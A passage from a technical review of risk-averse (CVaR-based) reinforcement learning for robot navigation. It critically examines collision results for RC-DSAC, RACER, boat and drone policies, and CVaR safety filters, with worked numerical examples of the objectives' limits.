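| RC-DSAC, risk-neutral (β = 1) | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| RC-DSAC, CVaR level 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| RC-DSAC, best setting | 0.48 | 0.17 |

At CVaR level 0.5, RC-DSAC had 66% fewer collisions than SAC with the narrow view and 82% fewer with sparse sensors. Doubling the collision cost reduced collisions by 10% and 50%, respectively. Read this way, the table supports the abstract's implication that the risk-neutral policy neglected avoidable collisions and that a heavier penalty was a poor substitute for risk aversion.

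The third row complicates both conclusions.

### How much of the gain came from risk aversion

At β = 1, RC-DSAC maximises average return, as SAC does, and has the same collision cost, but it collided much less than SAC. With the narrow view, SAC had 1.17 more collisions per run than RC-DSAC at CVaR level 0.5, and switching from SAC to RC-DSAC at β = 1 accounts for 0.61 of that difference, or about half. With sparse sensors, the same switch accounts for 1.07 of 1.33, or 80%.

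With the narrow view, one of the risk-averse policies also had a higher average return than SAC, 514.7 per run compared with 476.7, even though SAC is supposed to find the policy with the highest average return. Fewer collision penalties can explain at most 17.6 points of the 38-point difference, because that is all SAC lost to them. The rest must have come from better driving, such as faster progress or less time stuck against obstacles.

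In the two-route example, the risk-neutral policy accepts collisions because doing so raises its expected return. Here, SAC had more collisions and a lower return, so it had failed to find a better policy that existed. SAC's training objective differs slightly from the test score, because it discounts later rewards and includes a bonus for varied actions, but this seems unlikely to explain an 8% gap. NAVER LABS itself calls SAC "Pareto inferior" to nearly all the distributional policies, meaning that it was worse on one measure and no better on the other.

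It is not clear why learning quantiles would help a policy that only uses their average. Lyle and colleagues proved that the two kinds of critic behave alike in many simple settings, which suggests that any benefit depends on how deep networks learn. NAVER LABS repeats a common conjecture that predicting many quantiles forces the network to extract more information about its surroundings than predicting one average does.

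Other studies have found the same benefit. Ma and colleagues report that DSAC outperformed SAC on standard simulated control tasks, including risk-neutral ones. Bodnar and colleagues found that a quantile critic improved a robot arm's success at grasping objects, although risk-averse settings could improve it further. In navigation, Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated boat. On their hardest course, a deep Q-network succeeded in 66.7% of runs and a risk-neutral distributional version in 73.3%, but results varied enough between sets of layouts that the gap could be due to chance.

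However, RC-DSAC at β = 1 is an imperfect control. It shares its network and memory with all the cautious settings, so it learned partly from records of cautious driving, which may have made its own behaviour more cautious. If so, risk aversion also partly explains the results in the third row. A DSAC policy trained only to be risk-neutral would have settled this, but Choi and colleagues did not train one.

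The best evidence for risk aversion comes from comparing the third and fourth rows. Both rows show results from the same trained network with a different value for the input β, so lucky training cannot explain the difference between them. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduced collisions by 49% with the narrow view and by 47% with sparse sensors.

NAVER LABS also reports that RC-DSAC had fewer collisions at the cautious setting of β = 0.25 than at higher settings but earned less reward, which is the trade-off expected from the two-route example. A DSAC policy trained only at β = 0.25 had a much lower return than the other methods, and in a real office it wavered from side to side whenever it came near an obstacle. A policy that is very cautious from the start of training may gather too little experience to learn how to drive, while RC-DSAC could learn from its bolder runs. Bodnar and colleagues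 saw a more extreme case with robot arms, where some very conservative policies ended the attempt immediately because doing nothing carried no penalty.

### The comparison with a doubled collision cost

Suppose a manoeuvre returns a, or a − C if it ends in a collision, and the probability of a collision is p. As long as p is no greater than the CVaR level x,

$$\text{CVaR}_x = a - \frac{p}{x}\,C$$

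At level 0.5, this equals a − 2pC, which is also the average return when the collision cost is doubled. In a case this simple, CVaR at level 0.5 therefore leads to the same decisions as doubling the cost. For the passage, both give 10.0.

In real runs, the worst half may include runs in which the robot got stuck or had to take a long detour, as well as collisions, and CVaR gives all of them more weight. Still, the formula suggests that the two changes should have broadly similar effects on collisions, and with sparse sensors they did. Doubling the collision cost halved SAC's collisions, from 1.62 to 0.81, and CVaR at level 0.5 nearly halved RC-DSAC's, from 0.55 to 0.29. The risk-averse policy had far fewer collisions than SAC with the doubled cost mainly because RC-DSAC already collided less when risk-neutral.

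With the narrow view, the effects differed widely, at 10% and 49%. The extra weight on other bad returns may have mattered more there. Alternatively, the policy with the adjustable cost may not have learned its most cautious setting well. Twice the standard cost was at the edge of its training range, and a policy that has to cover many reward functions can do worse than one trained for a single purpose. In *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020) compared such an adaptable policy with nine specialised ones in three environments. The adaptable policy scored lower in 15 of the 27 comparisons, although they reasonably describe it as competitive.

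In both arrangements, RC-DSAC at its risk-neutral setting had fewer collisions than the policy with the doubled collision cost. The table therefore can't show that risk aversion works better than a higher collision cost, because the risk-averse policies had a quantile critic and the policy with the higher cost did not. A fair comparison would have given both a quantile critic.

Even when doubled, the collision cost was equivalent to only about six seconds of driving. If a developer would give up minutes or hours to avoid hitting somebody, the obvious experiment is to multiply the cost by 10, 100 and 1,000 and see when the robot stops moving. With a cautious CVaR setting, the developer doesn't need to choose that multiplier but still has to choose β. A β of 0.1 with a collision cost of 10 gives a rare collision only the weight it would have under a risk-neutral policy with a cost of 100.

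### One training run for each result

With 500 test runs per policy, chance in testing can't explain the larger differences in the table. If collisions were independent, SAC's average of 1.76 would have a standard error of about 0.06, and the gap between 1.76 and 1.58 would be only a little over twice its own standard error. Collisions probably come in clusters, which would make these standard errors larger, so it is less certain that doubling the collision cost reduced collisions with the narrow view.

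Random variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting values can drive quite differently. Choi and colleagues give no results for repeated training, and the spreads they report cover only differences between test runs.

The RC-DSAC results suggest that the training method matters a lot. When learning from stored runs, the main version of RC-DSAC drew new caution levels, while a second version reused the level recorded with each run. At β = 1, both versions have the same objective, but the second had 1.59 collisions per run with the narrow view and 1.00 with sparse sensors, compared with 1.15 and 0.55 for the main version. The difference is about 0.45 in each case, as large as many of the effects discussed here. By the second version's figures, the quantile critic reduced SAC's collisions by only 10% with the narrow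 view, instead of 35%.

The specialised policies from 2020 are even more erratic. Three of them trained with the same light penalties and differed only in how fast the robot could move, turn and accelerate. In one environment, they scored 240, 148 and 259, from the slowest robot to the fastest. There is no good reason for the medium-speed robot to do so much worse than both of the others, so luck in training or testing is the likely cause. Luck could also affect the split between critic and risk aversion, so that split is only a rough indication. The halving within one network is more reliable, but another network might respond more or less strongly to its caution setting.

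NAVER LABS also notes that the tests measured collisions and average return but not the risk-averse scores that the policies were trained to maximise. The tests therefore don't show whether the policy at CVaR level 0.5 had the best CVaR at that level. If it didn't, its lower collision rate may be partly a side effect of training.

### Frequent bumps and a real office

Collisions were not rare in this experiment. A run lasted about 140 seconds, so SAC with the narrow view hit something about every 80 seconds. Even the lowest rate in the table, 0.17 collisions per run, is roughly one every 14 minutes. NAVER LABS calls the collision rate "disappointing" and blames it partly on the sensors.

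The tests also did not measure how serious the collisions were. They show that risk aversion reduced common collisions, whereas the abstract is about rare, serious outcomes. The benefit may carry over to those outcomes, since a robot that keeps its distance from furniture also leaves more room for people. But an accident that happens once in 10,000 runs would probably not have occurred in the 5,000 training runs, so a risk-averse objective would have had no such accident to give extra weight to.

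The simulated tests used the simulator the policies had trained in, with new layouts but the same physics and sensors, so only the trials on a real robot tested what happens when the simulator's model is inaccurate. In those trials, each policy made two runs of 107.4 metres through a cluttered office. SAC collided three times in one run and twice in the other. Most of the risk-averse policies had no collisions, and no policy other than SAC had more than one across both runs.

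These numbers are too small to rank individual policies. If SAC and one of the others were equally prone to collisions, all five collisions would still happen to the same policy one time in 16. Two runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per run, by the same calculation as for clean test records. The fact that several policies all did better than SAC is stronger evidence. But the policies that NAVER LABS compared with SAC in the office all had quantile critics, so the trials can't separate the effect of risk aversion from that of the critic any better than the simulation could. Domain randomisation was also the same for every policy, so the trials can't show whether more of it would have prevented SAC's five collisions.

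## What risk-averse objectives guarantee, and how they have performed

Choi and colleagues gave robustness to modelling errors as one reason for training risk-averse policies. CVaR does have a form of this robustness, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended it from single gambles to whole runs.

Imagine an adversary who wants to make a policy's average return as low as possible. The adversary may change the probability of any outcome, but may not multiply it by more than 1/x. The lowest average they can reach is the CVaR at level x:

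$$\text{CVaR}_x(G) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi\, G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{x}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$$

G is the return and ξ is the factor for each outcome. The second condition keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

The adversary starts with the worst outcome and multiplies its probability by the full 1/x, then does the same with the next worst, and so on. After the worst fraction x of outcomes, the new probabilities add up to x × 1/x = 1, so the probabilities of all better outcomes must be multiplied by 0. The average is now the average of the worst fraction x of returns, which is the definition of CVaR.

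At level 0.05 the largest factor is 20. In the original two-route example, a run through the narrow passage returns 12, or −88 in the 1% of runs with a collision. The adversary raises the 1% to 20%, so the CVaR is

$$0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times (-88) = -8.0$$

The detour always returns 10.5, so its CVaR is 10.5, and a policy that maximises CVaR takes it. The passage's CVaR of −8.0 is also a lower bound on its average return in the real building, provided that collisions there are at most 20 times as frequent as in the simulator and the returns themselves are unchanged.

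In this example, a risk-neutral policy trained with 20 times the collision cost would give the same protection, but CVaR also covers bad outcomes that the developer didn't think to penalise.

### Where the guarantee stops

The factor of 20 is generous for common accidents and too small for very rare ones.

| Collision probability | Average return | CVaR at level 0.05 | Route chosen by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
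| 1% | 11.0 | −8.0 | Detour |
| 0.1% | 11.9 | 10.0 | Detour |
| 0.01% | 11.99 | 11.8 | Passage |

The risk-averse policy switches at a collision probability of 0.075%, or about one run in 1,300, compared with 1.5% for the risk-neutral policy. Below 0.075%, it still allows a risk of collision, for the same reason as the risk-neutral policy. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day through a passage with a collision probability of 0.01% would have about one collision a day.

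Lowering the level moves the switching point but does not remove it. It also makes learning harder, because the score stops changing once the collision probability exceeds the level. At level 0.05, a policy that collides on 60% of its runs through the passage scores −88, the same as one that collides on 6%. A robot that collides often at the start of training can therefore reduce its collisions tenfold without improving its score.

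The adversary can't make an outcome more likely if its probability is zero, since 20 times zero is zero. If the simulator has no glass doors, CVaR at any level omits the danger of driving into one. The same applies to a hazard that exists in the simulator but never occurred in training.

For whole runs, Chow and colleagues let the adversary alter the probabilities at each step, as long as the factors by which they change multiply to no more than 1/x along any run. Small errors can quickly exceed this limit. Suppose weak brakes make every step of a certain run 1% more likely in reality than in the simulator. After about 300 steps, the whole run is more than 20 times as likely, and Choi and colleagues' runs lasted 1,000 steps. The policy won't necessarily fail, because the guarantee on its average return still holds if no return is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the simulator.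 But a developer can't establish that this condition is met just by knowing that each step of the simulation is nearly right.

### Being cautious at every step

So far, CVaR has meant the average of the worst runs. Most risk-averse navigation policies instead choose, at each step, the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR, using the same level throughout. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that this need not give the best CVaR of the return over the whole run.

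This example adapts one of theirs by adding numbers and a delivery robot. The level is 0.05, and the robot earns 1 for a delivery. On 90% of runs, the main corridor is clear and the robot succeeds. On the other 10%, it finds the corridor blocked and can either give up, which earns 0.01, or try a second corridor, which earns 1 with a probability of 90% and otherwise nothing.

At the blocked corridor, the robot compares the worst 5% of outcomes for each option. The second corridor fails 10% of the time, so its worst 5% of outcomes are all failures and score 0. Giving up scores 0.01, so the robot gives up.

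Over whole runs, if the robot always gives up, 10% of runs earn 0.01, so the worst 5% average 0.01. If it always tries the second corridor, only 1% of runs earn nothing. The worst 5% then consist of that 1% and another 4% that earn 1, for an average of 0.8. The step-by-step rule therefore selects giving up, even though trying the second corridor has a higher average over the worst 5% of runs.

The mistake is to apply the same 5% level again once the robot has reached the blocked corridor. Only one run in ten gets there, so the worst 5% of those runs are 0.5% of all runs, and the robot is ten times more cautious than its operator asked. With a level of 50% at that point, the second corridor would score 0.8 and the robot would try it.

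A different objective, nested CVaR, is defined by applying CVaR at every step to the next step's CVaR. Rigter illustrates it with steps that turn out well or badly with equal probability. At level 0.5, nested CVaR evaluates a run as if every step turned out badly. If each bad step loses a second, the nested CVaR over ten steps is a loss of ten seconds, which happens once in 1,024 runs, while the worst half of runs lose 6.2 seconds on average. Nested CVaR at least has a consistent theory, but Lim and Malik showed that the usual step-by-step rule doesn't maximise nested CVaR either.

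The problem also affects actor-critic methods. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes training the actor towards the critic's CVaR as a similar strategy. Choi and colleagues train their actor this way, so their policy at level 0.5 is not guaranteed to have the best whole-run CVaR at that level.

A developer can still use the robustness property, because it holds for any fixed policy, however it was trained. Running the finished policy 10,000 times in the simulator and averaging the worst 500 returns gives an estimate of its whole-run CVaR at level 0.05, to which the factor of 20 applies. The developer loses only the assurance that no other policy would have scored better.

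### Repairing the objective

Since the level is wrong after bad luck, one obvious fix is to adjust it during the run. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does this and said it would find the best policy. Other researchers adopted it, including for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues found a counterexample to Chow and colleagues' claim (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

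A robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability, and the level is 0.5. Room B always returns 10. In room A the robot can accept 0 or gamble on a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. If it gambles, the worst half of its runs consists of the 20% of all runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, which together average −14. If it accepts 0, the worst half averages 0, which is the best it can do.

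The algorithm calculates 4 because it lets the robot choose its action after seeing how the adversary has divided the extra probability between the rooms, whereas a real robot has to choose first. Making the calculation finer doesn't correct this error. The error affects only the search for the best policy, so the robustness property still holds.

A sounder repair keeps a running total of the rewards so far, the device that Ávila Pires and colleagues call stock. It uses another way of writing CVaR:

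$$\text{CVaR}_x(G) = \max_{s}\ \left\{ s - \frac{1}{x}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s - G,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

Here s is a target return. For a given target, the robot only has to minimise its average shortfall, and the developer then picks the target with the highest result. At the blocked corridor, with a target of 1, giving up guarantees a shortfall of 0.99, while the second corridor has an average shortfall of 0.1, so the robot now correctly takes the second corridor.

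The original 2011 version of this method is awkward to train, because the robot learns its shortfall only at the end of the run. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, also prove that learning can settle on a value of zero for every situation, which is useless for choosing actions. They instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall. Ignoring discounting, a robot that is 3 short of its target and earns 1 gets a reward of 1. A robot that is already 2 above the target gets nothing for earning more, but losing 10 gives it a reward of −8, because it is then 8 short. Over a run, these rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one. The starting shortfall is fixed once the target is chosen, so the best policy is the same as in the original method. Muni and colleagues also prove that, with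 these rewards, learning converges to the right values.

They tested the method on a small grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 points for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. As the level fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and it switched to a longer, safer route somewhere between levels 0.6 and 0.5. One training run covers every level, since the level only determines the starting target.

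The method stores the running total in steps of a fixed size, and the upper bound on its error can be large. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a level of 0.05, the bound is 1,980 times the step size. Muni and colleagues expect that a neural network could handle the total without such steps, but they haven't tried it.

Lim and Malik had proposed a simpler fix that also tracks a target. The method is exact only when the best policy depends only on the current situation, and they left open whether it always converges. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses an extra variable to handle a wider family of risk measures with a distributional critic. The navigation systems described below still apply CVaR step by step.

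### Learning to drive fast off-road

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over uneven ground. The car learned in the real world, where every rollover can cause damage. They acknowledge that the best policy for the CVaR of a whole run would depend on past rewards, but they use one that ignores past rewards because it is easier to train.

Stachowicz and Levine's main addition deals with situations unfamiliar to the critic. They train several distributional critics separately and merge the predicted distributions into one. Suppose an action normally returns 50, and a rollover returns 0. Four of five critics predict no rollover, and the fifth predicts a 50% chance of one. The merged distribution then has a 10% chance of a rollover. Its average is 45, so a risk-neutral policy would change little, but its CVaR at level 0.1 is 0. In one simulated rollover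 that they examined, only one critic predicted the danger in advance. The average stayed high, but the CVaR dropped immediately.

Stachowicz and Levine are only partly right to argue that a larger penalty can't make a policy cautious in this way when the critics' predictions are uncertain. In the example, a larger rollover penalty would also reduce the fifth critic's prediction, which lowers the average. But in unfamiliar territory, the critics' predictions of how well things will go may differ without any critic predicting a rollover. The high and low predictions then largely cancel in the average, and only a risk-averse score falls.

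RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the CVaR of driving faster improves. Its rollover counts in simulation cover 250,000 training steps and are averaged over five runs.

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 287 | 5.9 m/s | 363 | 4.2 m/s |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 | 5.9 m/s | 315 | 4.2 m/s |
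| RACER | 69 | 6.8 m/s | 100 | 4.6 m/s |
| RACER without the uncertainty estimate | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.6 m/s |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.9 m/s | 152 | 4.7 m/s |

RACER had about three-quarters fewer rollovers than SAC and ended up slightly faster. Removing either the uncertainty estimate or the speed limit raised the number of rollovers by at least half, so risk aversion was only one of several causes of the reduction. The critic may also have contributed, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that rare crashes disturb an ordinary critic's estimates of the average, which would explain why SAC was slower as well as less safe.

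RACER also compares different levels of caution. Optimising for the worst 10% of returns led to far fewer failures and a higher speed than the risk-neutral setting. At 5% or less, the car became much slower. (The paper's notation runs the other way, so its 0.9 is level 0.1 here.) Moderate risk aversion therefore did not slow the car on this task. A rollover ended the run with no reward, so a car that crashed also lost the speed rewards it would have earned next.

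The real car's results also favour RACER, but they are much weaker evidence. SAC failed four times during training and RACER twice. If the two methods were equally prone to failure, six failures would split at least this unevenly 69% of the time. Two of SAC's failures happened above 2 metres per second and none of RACER's did, which is expected because RACER starts slowly. RACER's final speed was 3.3 metres per second and SAC's was 2.9.

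All these counts come from training, so they measure how safely the car learned rather than how safely the finished policy drives. Stachowicz and Levine say they don't aim to provide the kind of safety constraint a full-size autonomous car would need.

### Boats and drones

A distributional critic lets developers train a policy normally and add caution afterwards, without retraining, by averaging only the lower quantiles instead of all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated boat that had to reach a goal among obstacles and whirlpools it couldn't sense. The easiest version had six obstacles and four whirlpools. The table gives success rates over 150 layouts.

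| Setting at run time | Risk-neutral training | Training with varied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| CVaR level 0.75 | 92.0% | 96.7% |
| CVaR level 0.5 | 54.7% | 94.7% |
| CVaR level 0.25 | 30.7% | 8.7% |
| Robust weighting | not tested | 97.3% |

With risk-neutral training, setting the CVaR level to 0.25 cut the success rate by two-thirds. In 68% of runs the boat hit something or left the permitted area, which Zhang and colleagues also count as a collision. Only 1.3% of runs ran out of time, so few failures were due to the boat staying put.

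The likely reason is that the critic's predictions no longer matched the boat's behaviour. A critic trained risk-neutrally predicts what will happen if the boat takes one action now and then acts risk-neutrally, but at level 0.25 the boat never acts risk-neutrally. It may turn away from an obstacle because the prediction is based on it heading for the goal afterwards, and then turn away again at the next step. The successful runs took 83 seconds on average instead of 35 and used less energy, which would fit a boat that kept delaying its move towards the goal while the current carried it along.

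Choi and colleagues' policy became safer when they lowered its level at run time, but it had trained at every level, so its critic had learned what happens when the robot keeps driving that cautiously. Zhang and colleagues' drone experiment fits this explanation. Its comparison policy trained with a CVaR level drawn at random for each run, and did better at 0.5 than at any other fixed level. No experiment trained the same boat both ways, so this explanation is an inference.

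Training with varied preferences gives the quantiles random weights at each decision, which can emphasise any part of the return distribution, good or bad. After 50,000 steps these weights count for only about a tenth, so by the end the training is close to risk-neutral. Training this way made the boat far more tolerant of level 0.5, but at level 0.25 it succeeded even less often than the boat with ordinary training.

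Robust weighting replaces CVaR at run time. For each action, the program finds the least favourable set of quantile weights within a very small distance of equal weighting. A typical weight can differ from the others by only about 10%. By the same distance measure, CVaR at level 0.25 is nearly 280 times as far from equal weighting. The 97.3% therefore comes from a policy that is barely risk-averse. Switching from risk-neutral to robust weighting accounts for 1.3 percentage points of it, or two runs in 150.

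On the hardest course, with ten obstacles and eight whirlpools, the success rate rose from 73.3% with ordinary risk-neutral training to 82.7% with varied preferences and 86.7% with robust weighting added. Training with varied preferences again produced most of the improvement. The full method had a collision rate of 13.3%.

Results for the indoor drone, which had only four range sensors, were mixed:

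| Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR level varied in training, best fixed level (0.5) | 70.2% | 6.2% |
| Varied preferences, robust weighting | 84.3% | 7.0% |
| Varied preferences, more cautious near obstacles | 75.7% | 5.2% |

The new method reached the goal much more often than the older one, mainly because it ran out of time less often. It did not collide less often, although Zhang and colleagues claim fewer collisions in general in their abstract. Making the drone more cautious near obstacles gave the lowest collision rate but lowered the success rate by 8.7 percentage points. However, differences of one or two percentage points in collision rate are within the variation between test sets. All of these results come from simulation.

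### Adding explicit safety constraints

A risk-averse objective still allows a policy to accept collisions in exchange for progress. Some recent systems also apply CVaR to a constraint that the robot must satisfy at every step, even when breaking it would earn more reward.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, combined a learned policy with a layer that corrects its commands. For each nearby obstacle, the layer calculates

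$$h = d^2 - R^2$$

where d is the distance between the centres of robot and obstacle, and R is the distance at which they touch. A standard safety rule requires

$$\dot h + \alpha_0 h \ge 0$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α₀ is a positive constant. The robot may approach an obstacle, but it has to do so more slowly as the gap closes. Since the obstacle's next movement is uncertain, the left-hand side is uncertain too. DiffCVaR requires its CVaR to be at least zero, so the rule must hold on average over the worst fraction of predicted movements. The layer then applies the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. The policy trains with the layer in place and also learns how much risk to allow for each obstacle and how much extra clearance to keep.

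In a simulated square of 12 by 12 metres with 20 moving obstacles, the policy collided in 19.6% of 500 runs without the layer and in 2.6% with it when the policy could choose both its risk allowance and its clearance. With both fixed, the layer reduced collisions only to 14.4%. Letting the policy choose only its clearance reduced them to 7.6%, while letting it choose only the risk allowance made almost no difference. It is unclear how much time the layer adds, because a successful run with the full system takes 14.4 seconds in one set of results and 6.9 seconds in another.

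The formal guarantee behind DiffCVaR is very weak at the settings Wang and colleagues used, so the evidence for its good performance comes from testing. They allowed a total risk of up to 0.5 per step, and a run of 6.9 seconds has 69 steps. The basic bound on the probability of a safe run is therefore 0.5⁶⁹, or practically zero, and a tighter version gives only about 1 in 5 million. To guarantee a 90% chance of a safe run, the allowance would have to be about 0.0015 per step. The system may also break the rule when no command satisfies it for all nearby obstacles.

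The simulator also gave the layer the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements. With 30 obstacles instead of 20, the collision rate rose to 7.8%, still much lower than for the other methods in that test. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a crowd denser than in training, but not one that moves in ways to which the layer assigns zero probability.

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, separated the effect of CVaR from that of the safety check more clearly. Their system is a planner, with no learned policy. At each step it samples possible movements of nearby obstacles, predicts the outcome of each command, and scores the command by its average progress minus the CVaR of its risk. A separate filter then rejects commands that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle in the next moments. They tested four versions of the planner in narrow passages with moving obstacles, with 60 simulated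 runs each. Three of the versions isolate the two parts:

| Version | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR and filter | 0% | 100% |
| Average risk and filter | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| CVaR without filter | 46.7% | 18.3% |

Replacing CVaR with the average led to one more collision in 60 runs, which could easily be chance. Removing the filter led to 28. In another simulator, Han and Zhu put the filter, without CVaR, behind a standard navigation program, and collisions fell from 46.7% to 3.3%.

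The two older planners, DWA and TEB, collided in nearly every run through the narrow passages, but Han and Zhu had written simplified versions of them for that test. They used the maintained versions on a public benchmark with moving obstacles, and there both planners succeeded more often than RCSP.
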